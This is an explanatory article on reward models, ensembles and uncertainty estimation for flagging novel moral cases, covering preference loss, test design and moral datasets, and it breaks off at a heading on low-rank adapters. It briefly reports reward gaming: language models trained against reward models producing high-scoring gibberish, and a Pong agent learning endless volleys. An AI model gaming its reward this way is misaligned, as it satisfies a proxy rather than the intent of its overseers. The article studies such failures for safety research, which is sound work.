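# Using disagreement among reward and value models to detect unfamiliar moral cases

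## Reward models, ensembles and unfamiliar moral cases

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores answers to prompts. A higher score means that people would be more likely to prefer the answer. Developers of AI assistants fit a reward model to human judgements, then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model will score any text, including answers to moral questions unlike any that people judged, and those scores look the same as scores based on thousands of judgements.

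One proposed safeguard is to train an ensemble, which is a set of models, called members, that all do the same task. The members' disagreement is the spread of their outputs on one input. If the spread is wide, the developer treats the case as unfamiliar and can pass it to a person or give the score less weight. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from summaries, dialogue, video games and simulated robots, so applying it to moral questions is still largely an extrapolation.

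### From comparisons to a number

People find it easier to pick the better of two things than to grade either on a scale. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare short clips of simulated robots and Atari games because comparisons were more consistent than absolute scores.

To get from comparisons to scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from the assumption that each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability

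$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a neural network whose output can be any real number. Writing $p_i = e^{r_i}$ removes the restriction, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the gap between the two scores matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points predicts how often one player beats the other.

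For a prompt $x$, an answer $y^+$ that the judge preferred and an answer $y^-$ that the judge rejected, the training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big),$$

averaged over all the comparisons. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make that average small, which amounts to making the observed choices as probable as possible.

Suppose someone has lost a colleague's book and asks an assistant what to say. The reward model gives 2.0 to an answer that advises owning up and 0.5 to one that suggests blaming the post. The gap is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a judge prefers owning up is $\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$. The loss is $-\ln 0.82 \approx 0.20$ if the judge does prefer it and $-\ln 0.18 \approx 1.70$ if the judge prefers the lie. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap is one minus the probability given to the judge's choice, so it is about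 four and a half times as large when the judge prefers the lie.

Adding ten to both scores would not change the result of this calculation. A score of 2.0 therefore has no fixed meaning by itself, and two ensemble members can differ by ten points on every answer and still predict exactly the same choices. *RewardUQ* (2026), a systematic comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, warns that this arbitrary offset can inflate the standard deviation across members unless training also pulls the scores towards zero.

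### Moral ratings and estimates of future reward

The term "value model" covers two different things. It can mean a model that gives a moral rating to an action, an outcome or a state of affairs, say a number between −1 and 1 for "he read his sister's diary", after training on ratings or choices that people supplied. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, it means an estimate of how much reward the agent will collect from a given state onwards:

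$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\big],$$

with $\gamma$ a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Disagreement means different things in moral-rating models and in reinforcement-learning value models. When several moral-rating models disagree about an action, a likely reason is that the human ratings did not make clear how to judge it. Value models, which estimate future reward, can disagree about a state merely because the agent has seldom visited it, and such a state need not be morally unusual. If they all learn from the same faulty reward, they may also agree closely about a state where that reward is wrong. An ensemble of value models is therefore an indirect way to find unfamiliar moral cases, and reward models and moral-rating models are better suited to it.

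### Scores with no judgements behind them

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a reward model on everyday judgements about lying, promises and theft, involving situations such as wrong change in a shop, a missed visit to a friend in hospital, or a bicycle stolen from a yard. A family whose father has died then asks the assistant to use his letters and messages to speak as him and approve a change to his will.

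Lying, promises and theft are all relevant to this request, but none of them settles it. The assistant deceives nobody in the conversation, because the family set up the imitation themselves, and it breaks no promise of its own. An heir may lose money, but whether that resembles theft depends on how much an approval counts when it comes from a program imitating a dead man, and no judgement in the training data addresses that. The request is therefore a novel moral case, meaning a situation whose morally relevant features the training judgements did not cover.

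The reward model still scores the request. Suppose the model gives 1.8 to an answer in which the assistant plays the father and approves the change, and −0.7 to one in which the assistant declines to approve anything and instead offers to collect what the father wrote about the house. The gap of 2.5 gives a predicted preference of 0.92 for the first answer. The model could also predict 0.92 for a question about the stolen bicycle on which 92 out of 100 judges took the same side.

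This is because the loss contains one term for each comparison in the training set and no term for anything else, so it doesn't penalize any score the network gives in the case of the will. The network still outputs a score there, based on whatever patterns happened to fit the bicycles and the hospital visits. The sigmoid then converts the gap between two scores into an estimate of how often judges would choose one answer *given those scores*, with no allowance for uncertainty about the scores themselves.

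The general term for this situation in machine learning is distributional shift, meaning that the inputs a system meets in use come from a different distribution than its training inputs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed it among five practical research problems about accidents. The researchers had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do very badly on noisy ones while reporting high confidence. In their fictional example, a cleaning robot that has never met an animal washes the office pets with soap. They want a system under shift to perform well often, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. Disagreement among models could help with detection, but it does not by itself improve the models' scores.

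Reward models have failed in practice on inputs unlike their training data. When Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model only on comparisons from the start of an agent's training, the agent later reached situations those comparisons did not cover. In the video game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) say it is common for a language model trained against a reward model to end up producing gibberish that scores highly. In both cases the training process itself pushed the inputs away from the data, whereas a family's odd request can fall outside the data without any such pressure.

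### Why several models might reveal the gap

*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) illustrates the reasoning with a simple guessing game. A teacher holds a hidden threshold between 0 and 1, and the learner sees numbers labelled as above or below it. If the highest number labelled below is 0.4 and the lowest labelled above is 0.7, every threshold between 0.4 and 0.7 fits all the data. The set of all thresholds that fit is called the version space.

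Several learners drawn at random from that set must agree on 0.2 and 0.9, because every threshold that fits the examples gives the same answer there. They can disagree on 0.55, and any disagreement shows that the examples leave the answer open. Seung and colleagues used this disagreement to choose the next question, asking the teacher about an input that half the learners put above the threshold and half below. As the number of learners grows, each such question comes closer to cutting the version space in half and yielding one full bit of information. In the two toy problems they studied, the error fell exponentially with the number of questions. With questions picked at random, it fell much more slowly, following an inverse power law.

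The same thing can happen with moral judgements. If every act of impersonation that people condemned in the developer's training data also deceived the person on the other end, a model that marks down impersonation and a model that marks down deception would fit those comparisons equally well. They would disagree about the case of the dead father, where the listeners know they are hearing an impersonation. Gleave and Irving write that many parameter settings of a reward model make similar predictions on a finite training set but may disagree on novel inputs.

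Models can agree and still be wrong. In the guessing game, unanimity across the *whole* version space guarantees a right answer, because the version space includes the true threshold. This guarantee requires labels without errors and a target that the learner can represent perfectly, and human moral judgements meet neither condition. Even in the game, the guarantee fails for a small committee. The input 0.55 lies halfway between 0.4 and 0.7, so each learner drawn at random is equally likely to place it above or below the threshold. Two learners therefore agree by chance half the time, and five agree one time in sixteen.

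That last figure depends on the five draws being independent. If the second learner is a near-copy of the first, its agreement adds almost nothing. The assumption behind the whole method is that members err independently, or close to it, on the inputs that matter, and a little algebra shows what happens as it fails. Let each of $M$ members give the true score plus an error with mean zero and variance $s^2$, and let the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$. Then

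$$\text{expected variance across members} = s^2(1 - \rho),$$

$$\text{expected squared error of the average} = s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{M}\right).$$

If five members each have error variance $s^2 = 1$ and their errors are uncorrelated, the variance across members is 1 and the squared error of their average is 0.2. If the correlation rises to 0.9, the variance falls to 0.1 and the squared error rises to 0.92, so the members disagree less even though their average is less accurate. A bias that all members share on a case, such as a preference for comforting the bereaved, does not affect the variance. Members that start from the same pretrained language model are especially liable to such shared errors.

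A developer also cannot check the assumption on familiar inputs alone, because ensemble members may make different mistakes in familiar cases about bicycles but the same mistake in unfamiliar cases about wills.

### From image classifiers to reward ensembles

The current method comes from image recognition. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed training about five neural networks on the same data, each with different random starting weights and the examples in a different order. The paper cites an older result on random forests (ensembles of decision trees), which bounds the ensemble's error by the strength of the individual trees and the correlation between them, so the members should be accurate and different from one another.

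Researchers tested ensembles on unfamiliar inputs by training networks on images of handwritten digits and then showing them images of letters. No digit could be the right answer, so ideally the networks would spread probability evenly over all ten. As the researchers added networks, the average prediction on letters moved towards that even spread faster than it did with Monte Carlo dropout, a technique that takes less computation and gets several predictions from one network by switching off random units.

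The networks agreed most strongly on the letter "I". It was as foreign to the training set as any other letter, but the ensemble couldn't detect this because an "I" looks like a 1. An ensemble can miss an unfamiliar moral case for the same reason. Assistants get many harmless requests to write in somebody's voice, for a speech or a birthday card. If the training data include such requests, every model in the ensemble may treat a request to speak as a dead man as another of the same kind.

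In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied ensembles to learned rewards. They trained three reward models, each on a random resample of the human comparisons, and averaged the normalised outputs. To choose which comparisons to request, they drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. Gleave and Irving interpret the results as a gain in efficiency in around three quarters of the tasks, but Christiano and colleagues call the method a crude approximation and report that in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. In their own experiments on summaries of Reddit posts, Gleave and Irving found no gain over random choice and suspected that their ensemble members were too similar.

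Disagreement has to meet a lower standard in these experiments than it would as a safeguard. When it is used to choose questions, it only has to pick pairs that are more informative on average, and missing one does little harm. A safeguard has to be judged by the unfamiliar moral cases it fails to catch.

### Doubt from missing data and doubt from divided judges

A model's prediction about a comparison can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the judgements themselves, which more data of the same kind would not remove. Christiano and colleagues built some aleatoric uncertainty into their model by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

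*RewardUQ* sets out a standard way to separate them. Let $Y$ be 1 if the judge prefers the first answer and 0 otherwise, let $X$ be the prompt with its two answers, and let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of a model. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid X] = \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, \theta]\big] + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid X, \theta]\big].$$

The first term on the right is epistemic uncertainty, which measures how much the predicted probability varies across plausible models. The second is aleatoric uncertainty, which measures how unpredictable the judge's choice remains, on average, once a model is fixed. An ensemble approximates the range of plausible models. If member $k$ predicts probability $q_k$, the epistemic term is the variance of the $q_k$ and the aleatoric term is the average of $q_k(1 - q_k)$. Invented figures for four members show how the two terms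 behave.

| Case | Members' probabilities | Average | Variance between members (epistemic) | Average variance within members (aleatoric) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, judges mostly agree | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Familiar, judges divided | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Novel, members differ | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Novel, members share an error | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 |

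An ensemble can distinguish divided judges from a gap in the data when the prediction is 0.5, which a single model's output cannot do. But the ensemble cannot distinguish the top row from the bottom one. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) measures uncertainty as the variance in predicted preference probability across an ensemble of reward models, much as Christiano and colleagues did nine years earlier.

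Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty depends on assumptions about how judgements are made. *RewardUQ* makes the usual assumption that all judges share a single fixed reward function and that randomness enters only when a judge makes a choice. This assumption fits moral questions poorly. If half the judges firmly believe that one may lie to spare a dying relative and half firmly believe that one may not, no single reward function describes both groups, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the same probability of 0.5 as it would if the judges were tossing coins. Such a question is a contested case, meaning a familiar situation on which people are known to disagree. Gleave and Irving conjecture that aleatoric uncertainty in their data on summaries varied widely between comparisons and was often large enough to obscure the epistemic uncertainty. This problem may well be worse for moral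 judgements.

A case can also move from one kind of doubt to the other. Suppose the developer asks a thousand people about the dead father's will and retrains the ensemble on their answers. If nine in ten reject the approval, the members should converge on that. If opinion divides evenly, they should converge on 0.5, and the disagreement among them disappears even though the question is as hard as before. An alarm triggered by disagreement would then not go off. That is correct if the alarm is meant to find gaps in the data, but it is a failure if a person ought to decide such cases and the alarm is supposed to find them all.

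## Deciding which cases should be flagged and building a test

A developer who wants to test whether disagreement detects unfamiliar moral cases must first decide which cases it should detect. A request to speak as a dead father and approve a change to his will is unfamiliar because of what it asks, whereas an ordinary lie about the same will, described in legal jargon, is unfamiliar only in its wording. If a detector flags both kinds of case, reviewers will spend time on the ones with unusual wording and may never get to requests like the first.

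### Four requests about the same father

Suppose the training data cover everyday lying, promises and theft, as before, along with many harmless requests to write in somebody's voice.

| Case | Variant of the example | Do the training judgements cover it? | Should the detector flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel case | The family asks the assistant to speak as the dead father and approve a change to his will. | No | Yes |
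| Contested case | The father is dying and asks whether his sons have made peace. They have not, and his daughter wants help telling him that they have. | Yes, and the judges split evenly | No, though another signal may |
| Reworded case | A brother read the will, saw that it did not leave him the house, and told his sister that it did. She describes this in the style of a solicitor's letter. | Yes | No |
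| Look-alike case | The family often asks for a toast in the late father's voice for the family company's meeting. This time they ask for his vote. | Only the toast | Yes |

With both the vote and the will, a program's words would count as a decision by a man who can no longer make one, so both requests are novel moral cases. The vote request is harder to detect because its text differs by one word from requests that the data cover well.

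The deathbed lie is a hard but familiar case, and collecting more judgements would only confirm that people are split. Someone has to decide, as a matter of policy, what an assistant should do when its users disagree. A developer could send such cases to a person whenever the average prediction is near 0.5, without measuring disagreement among the models. A developer who wants a single alarm for novel and contested cases should still test it on each kind separately, because a detector that catches the contested cases and misses the novel ones could look adequate overall.

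A practical test has to define "novel" relative to the comparisons that people judged, which the developer can search. The language model's pretraining text may include a good deal about chatbots that imitate the dead, but the developer usually cannot search all of that text.

### Making cases unfamiliar on purpose

The simplest way to get unfamiliar cases with recorded right answers is to label every comparison by moral topic, set aside a whole topic, such as obligations to the dead, and train the ensemble on the rest. Setting aside comparisons at random would not work, because many similar ones would remain in the training data. The familiar group should consist of comparisons from the remaining topics that were not used in training. Using the training comparisons themselves would make the test too easy, since the ensemble members have already fitted them and will tend to agree. One topic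 may also be easy or hard by luck, so the developer should repeat the test with several topics, retraining the whole ensemble each time.

*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to choose which cases to hold out for testing. Its dataset contains 12,000 short narratives, each with a norm, a situation, an intention, and two actions that fulfil the intention, one of which breaks the norm. The researchers turned the norms into numerical vectors, grouped them into 1,000 clusters, measured how far each cluster lay from its nearest neighbour, and put stories from the most isolated clusters in the test set. The average distance was 0.05 in the training set and 0.16 in the test set, so the held-out norms were more unusual but perhaps not strange. They also came from everyday life, since the researchers had left out controversial norms. A developer who uses this method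 should have a person check that the isolated clusters differ morally, because the distance between two vectors can also reflect vocabulary.

The developer next adds contested cases, each with its recorded vote share and each from a topic that stayed in the training data. Some contested cases will look settled if few people vote on them. For example, if opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly divided and eight people vote, the result will be 7–1 or more lopsided about 7% of the time. The developer should set a minimum number of votes to keep contested cases out of the "familiar" group.

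The third ingredient is a set of paraphrases of familiar cases, which should not raise disagreement. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote each post in several ways, and two reviewers agreed that all 100 rewrites they checked kept the core conflict. Four chat models then judged the rewrites. Small edits, such as changing the weather or adding an irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about the same rate as when the models judged an unedited post again. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%.

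These were chat models giving verdicts, and reward models might behave differently. But the result suggests that a control set made only of small edits would be too easy to pass, because a detector that ignores a change to a detail such as the weather could still produce a false alarm whenever someone tells a familiar story in the third person.

The last type of test case is the minimal pair, two nearly identical texts that differ in one decisive fact. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses 73 such pairs to locate the parts of language models that respond to moral content. One pair contrasts lying to save innocent lives with lying to save face. The study also has 32 control pairs with no moral content, such as statements about the weather in Paris. A test of disagreement needs similar controls because an edit might raise disagreement even when it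 has no moral significance.

Models can miss the decisive fact. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, changed the meaning of 30 moral scenarios by slightly rewording them. In one, a man cuts off an elder's beard to "shame" him, and the new version changes "shame" to "shave". The average human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while the rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, went from −3.90 to −3.82. When an elderly neighbour shut out of a lift became an elderly mosquito, people's ratings rose from −2.36 to 1.22 and the model's from −3.47 to −3.28. The standard deviation of the model's ratings did increase, from 0.19 to 0.60, but their average was still far from the human one. In another scenario, where "broke the hand" of a wounded fighter became "took the hand", the model's rating moved slightly more than people's did.

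Most published minimal pairs are of limited use here because both halves are familiar. Any large collection of moral judgements will cover lies told to save a life and lies told to avoid embarrassment. To produce a look-alike case, the developer has to write pairs about a topic missing from the training data, as with the toast and the vote, and ask people to judge both versions.

### Scoring the detector

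AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random novel case gets a higher disagreement score than a random familiar one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three novel cases score 0.16, 0.09 and 0.02, and four familiar ones score 0.04, 0.03, 0.01 and 0. The first two novel cases each score higher than all four familiar ones, and the third scores higher than two. The novel case therefore scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, for an AUROC of about 0.83. A detector no better than chance gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

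The developer should calculate this separately for each group. The figure should be close to 1 for held-out topics and for the altered halves of the minimal pairs, and close to 0.5 for paraphrases compared with their originals. It should also be near 0.5 for contested cases compared with familiar ones if the disagreement score measures only epistemic uncertainty. The developer should also run the same calculation on a score that takes much less compute, such as one member's uncertainty or the length of the text. If that score does just as well, the ensemble adds nothing.

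Research on images gives a reason to expect look-alike cases to be the hardest to detect. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2022) separates images that look different from the training set but belong to a known class from images that look similar but belong to no known class. The first group resembles paraphrases and the second resembles look-alike cases. One large image classifier reached an AUROC of 89% on a standard set of unfamiliar photographs but 81% on artificial look-alikes. Ensembles of five networks also did worse on look-alikes than on the usual test images, even though the researchers had generated the look-alikes to make a different ensemble disagree.

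AUROC does not account for how rare novel cases are. Suppose a detector flags 80% of novel cases and 10% of familiar ones, and one request in a hundred is novel. Among 10,000 requests, it flags 80 of the 100 novel ones and 990 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so about 93% of its alarms are false. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much work each review takes and on the choice of threshold.

A risk–coverage curve comes closer to measuring what a developer cares about, which is how many mistakes remain after the system hands some cases to a person. The developer sorts cases from least to most disagreement and lets the ensemble decide only the first part of the list. Coverage is the fraction of cases that the ensemble decides, and risk is the fraction of those that it gets wrong. Suppose there are ten cases, and the ensemble is wrong on the fourth, eighth and ninth in the list. If it decides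 only the first five, coverage is 50% and risk is 20%, compared with a risk of 30% if it decides all ten.

| Coverage | Errors among cases decided | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| 70% | 1 of 7 | 14% |
| 40% | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| 30% | 0 of 3 | 0% |

Handing over the three cases with the most disagreement cuts the risk by more than half. Handing over three more raises it again, because this removes correct decisions but leaves an error in the case with the fourth-lowest disagreement. The members agree on a wrong answer in that case, so the developer would have to give up most of the coverage to remove it.

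If the members disagree about a novel case but their average is right, flagging it improves the AUROC without reducing the risk. Contested cases are hard to score because "wrong" has no clear meaning when judges split evenly. The developer can leave these cases out of the risk calculation and instead measure how far the predicted probability is from the recorded vote share.

### What the moral datasets contain

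The best-known moral dataset is ETHICS, introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020). It has more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. The researchers deliberately left out dilemmas, had workers relabel the examples, and discarded those with low agreement. For longer stories from Reddit, they required at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. This makes ETHICS a good source of familiar cases with settled answers.

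One of its tasks trains a value model in the sense used here. People ranked pairs of situations by how pleasant they would be, and the researchers fitted a scoring model to those rankings with the same loss developers use for reward models. The model scored winning $100,000 slightly higher than winning $101,000, and it rated "Everyone on Earth died" as more pleasant than being in a severe car accident.

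Hendrycks and colleagues also ran the experiment closest to the subject of this section. They collected about 1,000 Reddit stories on which voters had split, and tested whether a model's uncertainty separated these from clear-cut stories. They used three language models trained on ETHICS, and the AUROC was 58% for BERT-large, 69% for RoBERTa-large and 56% for ALBERT-xxlarge. Even the best model was more uncertain about a contested story than a clear-cut one only about seven times in ten. Each figure comes from a single model's uncertainty, and the test targeted contested cases, so the result provides little evidence about whether disagreement among models identifies novel ones. It does show that a classifier trained on clear-cut moral cases can be confident about questions that divide people.

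The ETHICS "Hard Test" split was selected for difficulty, though it could easily be mistaken for a set of novel cases. According to *Ethic-BERT* (2025), the dataset's creators trained two small language models, tested them on candidate examples, and kept the ones with the largest errors. A negation or a long sentence can make an example hard for a small model without raising any new moral question. RoBERTa-large averaged 68.0% on the normal test and 44.1% on the hard one.

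Newer models show hardly any gap between the normal and hard splits. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested ready-made reward models on pairs built from ETHICS and examined five of them closely. The five models' accuracy on the normal split ranged from 0.703 to 0.765, and none lost more than about 0.03 on the hard split. These accuracies can't be compared with the 2020 averages because the scoring rules differ, but the small gap suggests that the hard split is no longer a demanding test.

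In the same study, one 70-billion-parameter reward model chose the acceptable action in only 39.4% of properly matched commonsense pairs, which is worse than guessing. When the researchers reworded the prompt to include an instruction, it scored 99.6%. If a developer presented familiar cases in one format and novel cases in another, a difference this large could hide any effect of moral novelty. All the groups in a test should therefore share a format, unless the test is meant to measure the effect of wording.

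The richest source of contested cases is probably *SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021), which contains about 625,000 judgements on 32,000 real anecdotes from the Reddit forum mentioned above. It includes the vote counts instead of only the majority verdict. The median anecdote has eight votes, so the problem of small samples applies to many of them.

Their paper also has a way for a single model to separate contested cases from ones it knows little about, which an ordinary classifier's probabilities cannot do. Lourie and colleagues replaced the final layer of the network with one that outputs a positive number $\alpha_j$ for each verdict $j$. The predicted vote share is

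$$\frac{\alpha_j}{\sum_k \alpha_k},$$

and the total $\sum_k \alpha_k$ expresses how sure the model is of that share. With two verdicts, the outputs (1, 1) and (50, 50) both predict an even split. The standard deviation of the predicted share is about 0.29 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. In principle the first output would suit a novel case and the second a contested one.

The researchers tested how well their models predicted votes, not whether the total falls on unfamiliar stories. The new layer improved these predictions slightly. On the anecdotes, it cut RoBERTa's cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, from 1.046 to 1.030, while the estimated best possible score was 0.742. A simpler method that trained on the vote shares, with no separate measure of certainty, did just as well on the development set. The gain may therefore have come from using every vote, and it isn't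 evidence that the model can detect unfamiliar stories.

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) makes a bolder claim about Delphi, a system for predicting everyday moral judgements. It reports that Delphi, trained on 1.7 million judgements, generalised strongly to novel ethical situations. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as OK, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On unseen examples from the same collection of judgements, it predicted the right judgement 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. But "unseen" is a weak standard of novelty when the test and training examples come from the same collection. A question about a bicycle stolen from a yard can be unseen even if the model was trained on a hundred other bicycle thefts.

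Members of the public sent Delphi's online demonstration more than four million queries, which revealed both strengths and biases. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that the biases were pervasive and that Delphi was inconsistent. They also discussed the objections that such a system may reinforce the values it has learned and that contradictory judgements may not yield a consistent procedure. Schröder and colleagues object more generally that language models generalise to text that resembles their training text, and that we should not expect them to generalise to cases that resemble each other only in meaning. If they are right, look-alike cases are where a model like Delphi would go wrong without any outward sign.

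More recent work has improved the parts needed for such a test but has not combined them. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) groups moral dilemmas by how far people agree about them, which would be useful for the contested set. *MoralReason* (2025) trains language models to reason in a utilitarian or deontological way and reports large gains on scenarios outside the training distribution. Those gains measure whether the model applies the chosen theory to a new scenario, which it can do without detecting that the scenario is new.

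Ghazaryan and Dönmez also ran their five reward models on the *Moral Stories* test set of unusual norms and found accuracies between 0.880 and 0.951. The split makes a norm unfamiliar only to a model trained on the matching training set, and nobody had divided these reward models' training data that way, so the accuracies don't establish good performance on novel cases.

### No direct test on moral topics

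No published study appears to have measured ensemble disagreement on moral topics missing from the training data. It is therefore unknown whether the method finds novel moral cases, and related findings are mixed.

Some results are mildly encouraging. Schröder and colleagues report that language models differed greatly in their responses to the reworded items, which is consistent with disagreement tracking unfamiliarity. van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked each of their chat models about the same story many times and found that stories with more varied answers also tended to have verdicts that changed more under rewriting. The correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.49 in the main analysis, though the paper's abstract gives higher figures.

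Disagreement may mostly reflect ambiguity rather than novelty, though. On average, two of the four chat models in that study gave the same verdict on a story only about 71% of the time, even though the stories described everyday conflicts. A novel case would have to produce much more disagreement than that to stand out. Verdicts were least stable where a model had found nobody at fault, which suggests that much of the variation came from stories that could reasonably be judged either way.

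Weak models in an ensemble can also cause false alarms. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) tested 28 language models on moral scenarios. Most were appropriately uncertain about the ambiguous scenarios, but some had a clear preference. In several scenarios with an obvious answer, at least seven of the 28 strongly preferred the worse action. An ensemble of models like these would disagree about cases that people find easy.

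Much of the material for a first direct test already exists. After putting everything into one format, a developer could train an ensemble on the common norms in *Moral Stories* and measure its disagreement on the isolated ones, then add contested anecdotes from Scruples and rewrites made with van Nuenen and Sachdeva's method. The look-alike pairs would take the most new work, because the developer would have to think of a decisive fact that is missing from the training data, write the two versions, and collect enough human judgements to confirm that the fact is decisive.

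## Building an ensemble whose members differ

Training the same model five times on the same comparisons with no randomness would produce five identical copies. They would agree on every case, including the request to approve a change to a dead father's will. The developer therefore has to make the members differ, and the differences should produce little disagreement on cases that the training judgements settle and a lot on cases that they leave open.

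The methods range from switching off parts of one network to pretraining five separate language models. The resource estimates below assume five members and a backbone with 7 billion parameters, where the backbone is the pretrained language model from which the developer makes a reward model. The backbone turns a prompt and an answer into an embedding, here a list of 4,096 numbers, and a small final component called a head turns the embedding into a score.

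### Switching off parts of one network

Monte Carlo dropout needs no extra training if the developer already trained the reward model with dropout. The developer scores the same text five times, each time with a different random mask that switches off a fraction $p$ of the model's units. This takes the memory of one model. Masks throughout the network require five full passes, but masks applied only to the embedding that the backbone outputs require one, because that embedding is the same each time.

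The five members share every weight and differ only in which units are missing. Suppose the head is linear, so that the score is a sum of contributions $c_i$ from the units, and the units that stay on are scaled up to keep the average unchanged. The variance across masks is then

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i c_i^2.$$

This formula doesn't account for how many human judgements are behind the score. The variance is small when many units contribute a little each and large when a few contribute a lot. With $p = 0.1$, a score of 2.0 has a standard deviation of about 0.07 if 100 units contribute 0.02 each, and 0.33 if four units contribute 0.5 each. If the score for the request about the will depends on many units, the spread will be small no matter how unfamiliar the request is.

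### Several heads on one backbone

The developer can also freeze the backbone and train five heads on it. Each head in *RewardUQ* is a small neural network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), with two layers of 128 units. In this example each head has about 540,000 parameters, so five add 2.7 million, or 0.04% of the backbone's parameters. The developer can compute each training embedding once, store it and use it to train every head. Scoring a new case takes one pass through the backbone and very little extra computation.

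However, the heads receive only the embedding. If the backbone produces nearly the same embedding for a toast in the late father's voice and for his vote at the company meeting, each head will give the two nearly the same score, so heads that agree about the toast will also agree about the vote.

Linear heads show where disagreement comes from. A linear head multiplies the embedding $z$ by a list of weights $\theta$ and adds up the results. For a comparison between a preferred answer with embedding $z^+$ and a rejected one with embedding $z^-$, let $\Delta = z^+ - z^-$. The gradient of the loss is

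$$-\big(1 - \sigma(\theta \cdot \Delta)\big)\,\Delta,$$

so each update moves the weights along a difference that occurs in the training data. If the answers in the training data never differ in some direction, each head keeps its random starting weight there, and the heads will disagree about a new case in which the answers do differ in that direction. This is what a detector of unfamiliar cases should do.

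Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks weights towards zero during training, works against this. Where there are no data, it shrinks every head's weight to zero, and the heads end up agreeing because they all ignore the unfamiliar feature. Anchoring pulls each head towards its own random starting point instead. For a single weight, let $a$ be the value that the data favour, $h$ the strength of that evidence, $\theta_0$ the starting value and $\lambda$ the strength of the anchor. In a simplified version, training minimises

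$$\frac{h}{2}(\theta - a)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}(\theta - \theta_0)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \theta = \frac{h\,a + \lambda\,\theta_0}{h + \lambda}.$$

The spread across heads is therefore $\lambda/(h+\lambda)$ times the spread of their starting values. If $h$ is 99 times $\lambda$, 1% of the original spread survives, and if $h$ is zero, all of it survives. With tens of thousands of comparisons, $h$ will probably be at least slightly above zero in every direction, so in practice the surviving spread depends heavily on how strong the anchor is. *RewardUQ* searched for good training settings and chose some anchoring for eight of the ten backbones and none for the other two.

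Some of the spread can also come from the arbitrary offset in each member's scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with this by adding a small multiple of

$$\big(r(x, y^+) + r(x, y^-)\big)^2$$

to the loss, and *RewardUQ* adopts the same term. A pair of answers scored 12 and 10.5 has the same gap as a pair scored 0.75 and −0.75, but the squared sum is about 506 in the first case and zero in the second. Training therefore favours scores centred on zero, and any remaining spread is more likely to concern the case itself.

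*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) describes a variant with several linear heads on one backbone, in which the developer fine-tunes the backbone along with the heads. This takes about as much compute as fine-tuning one reward model, and the embedding can adapt to the preference data. But the heads still share that embedding, so the problem with the toast and the vote remains.

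### Low-rank adapters

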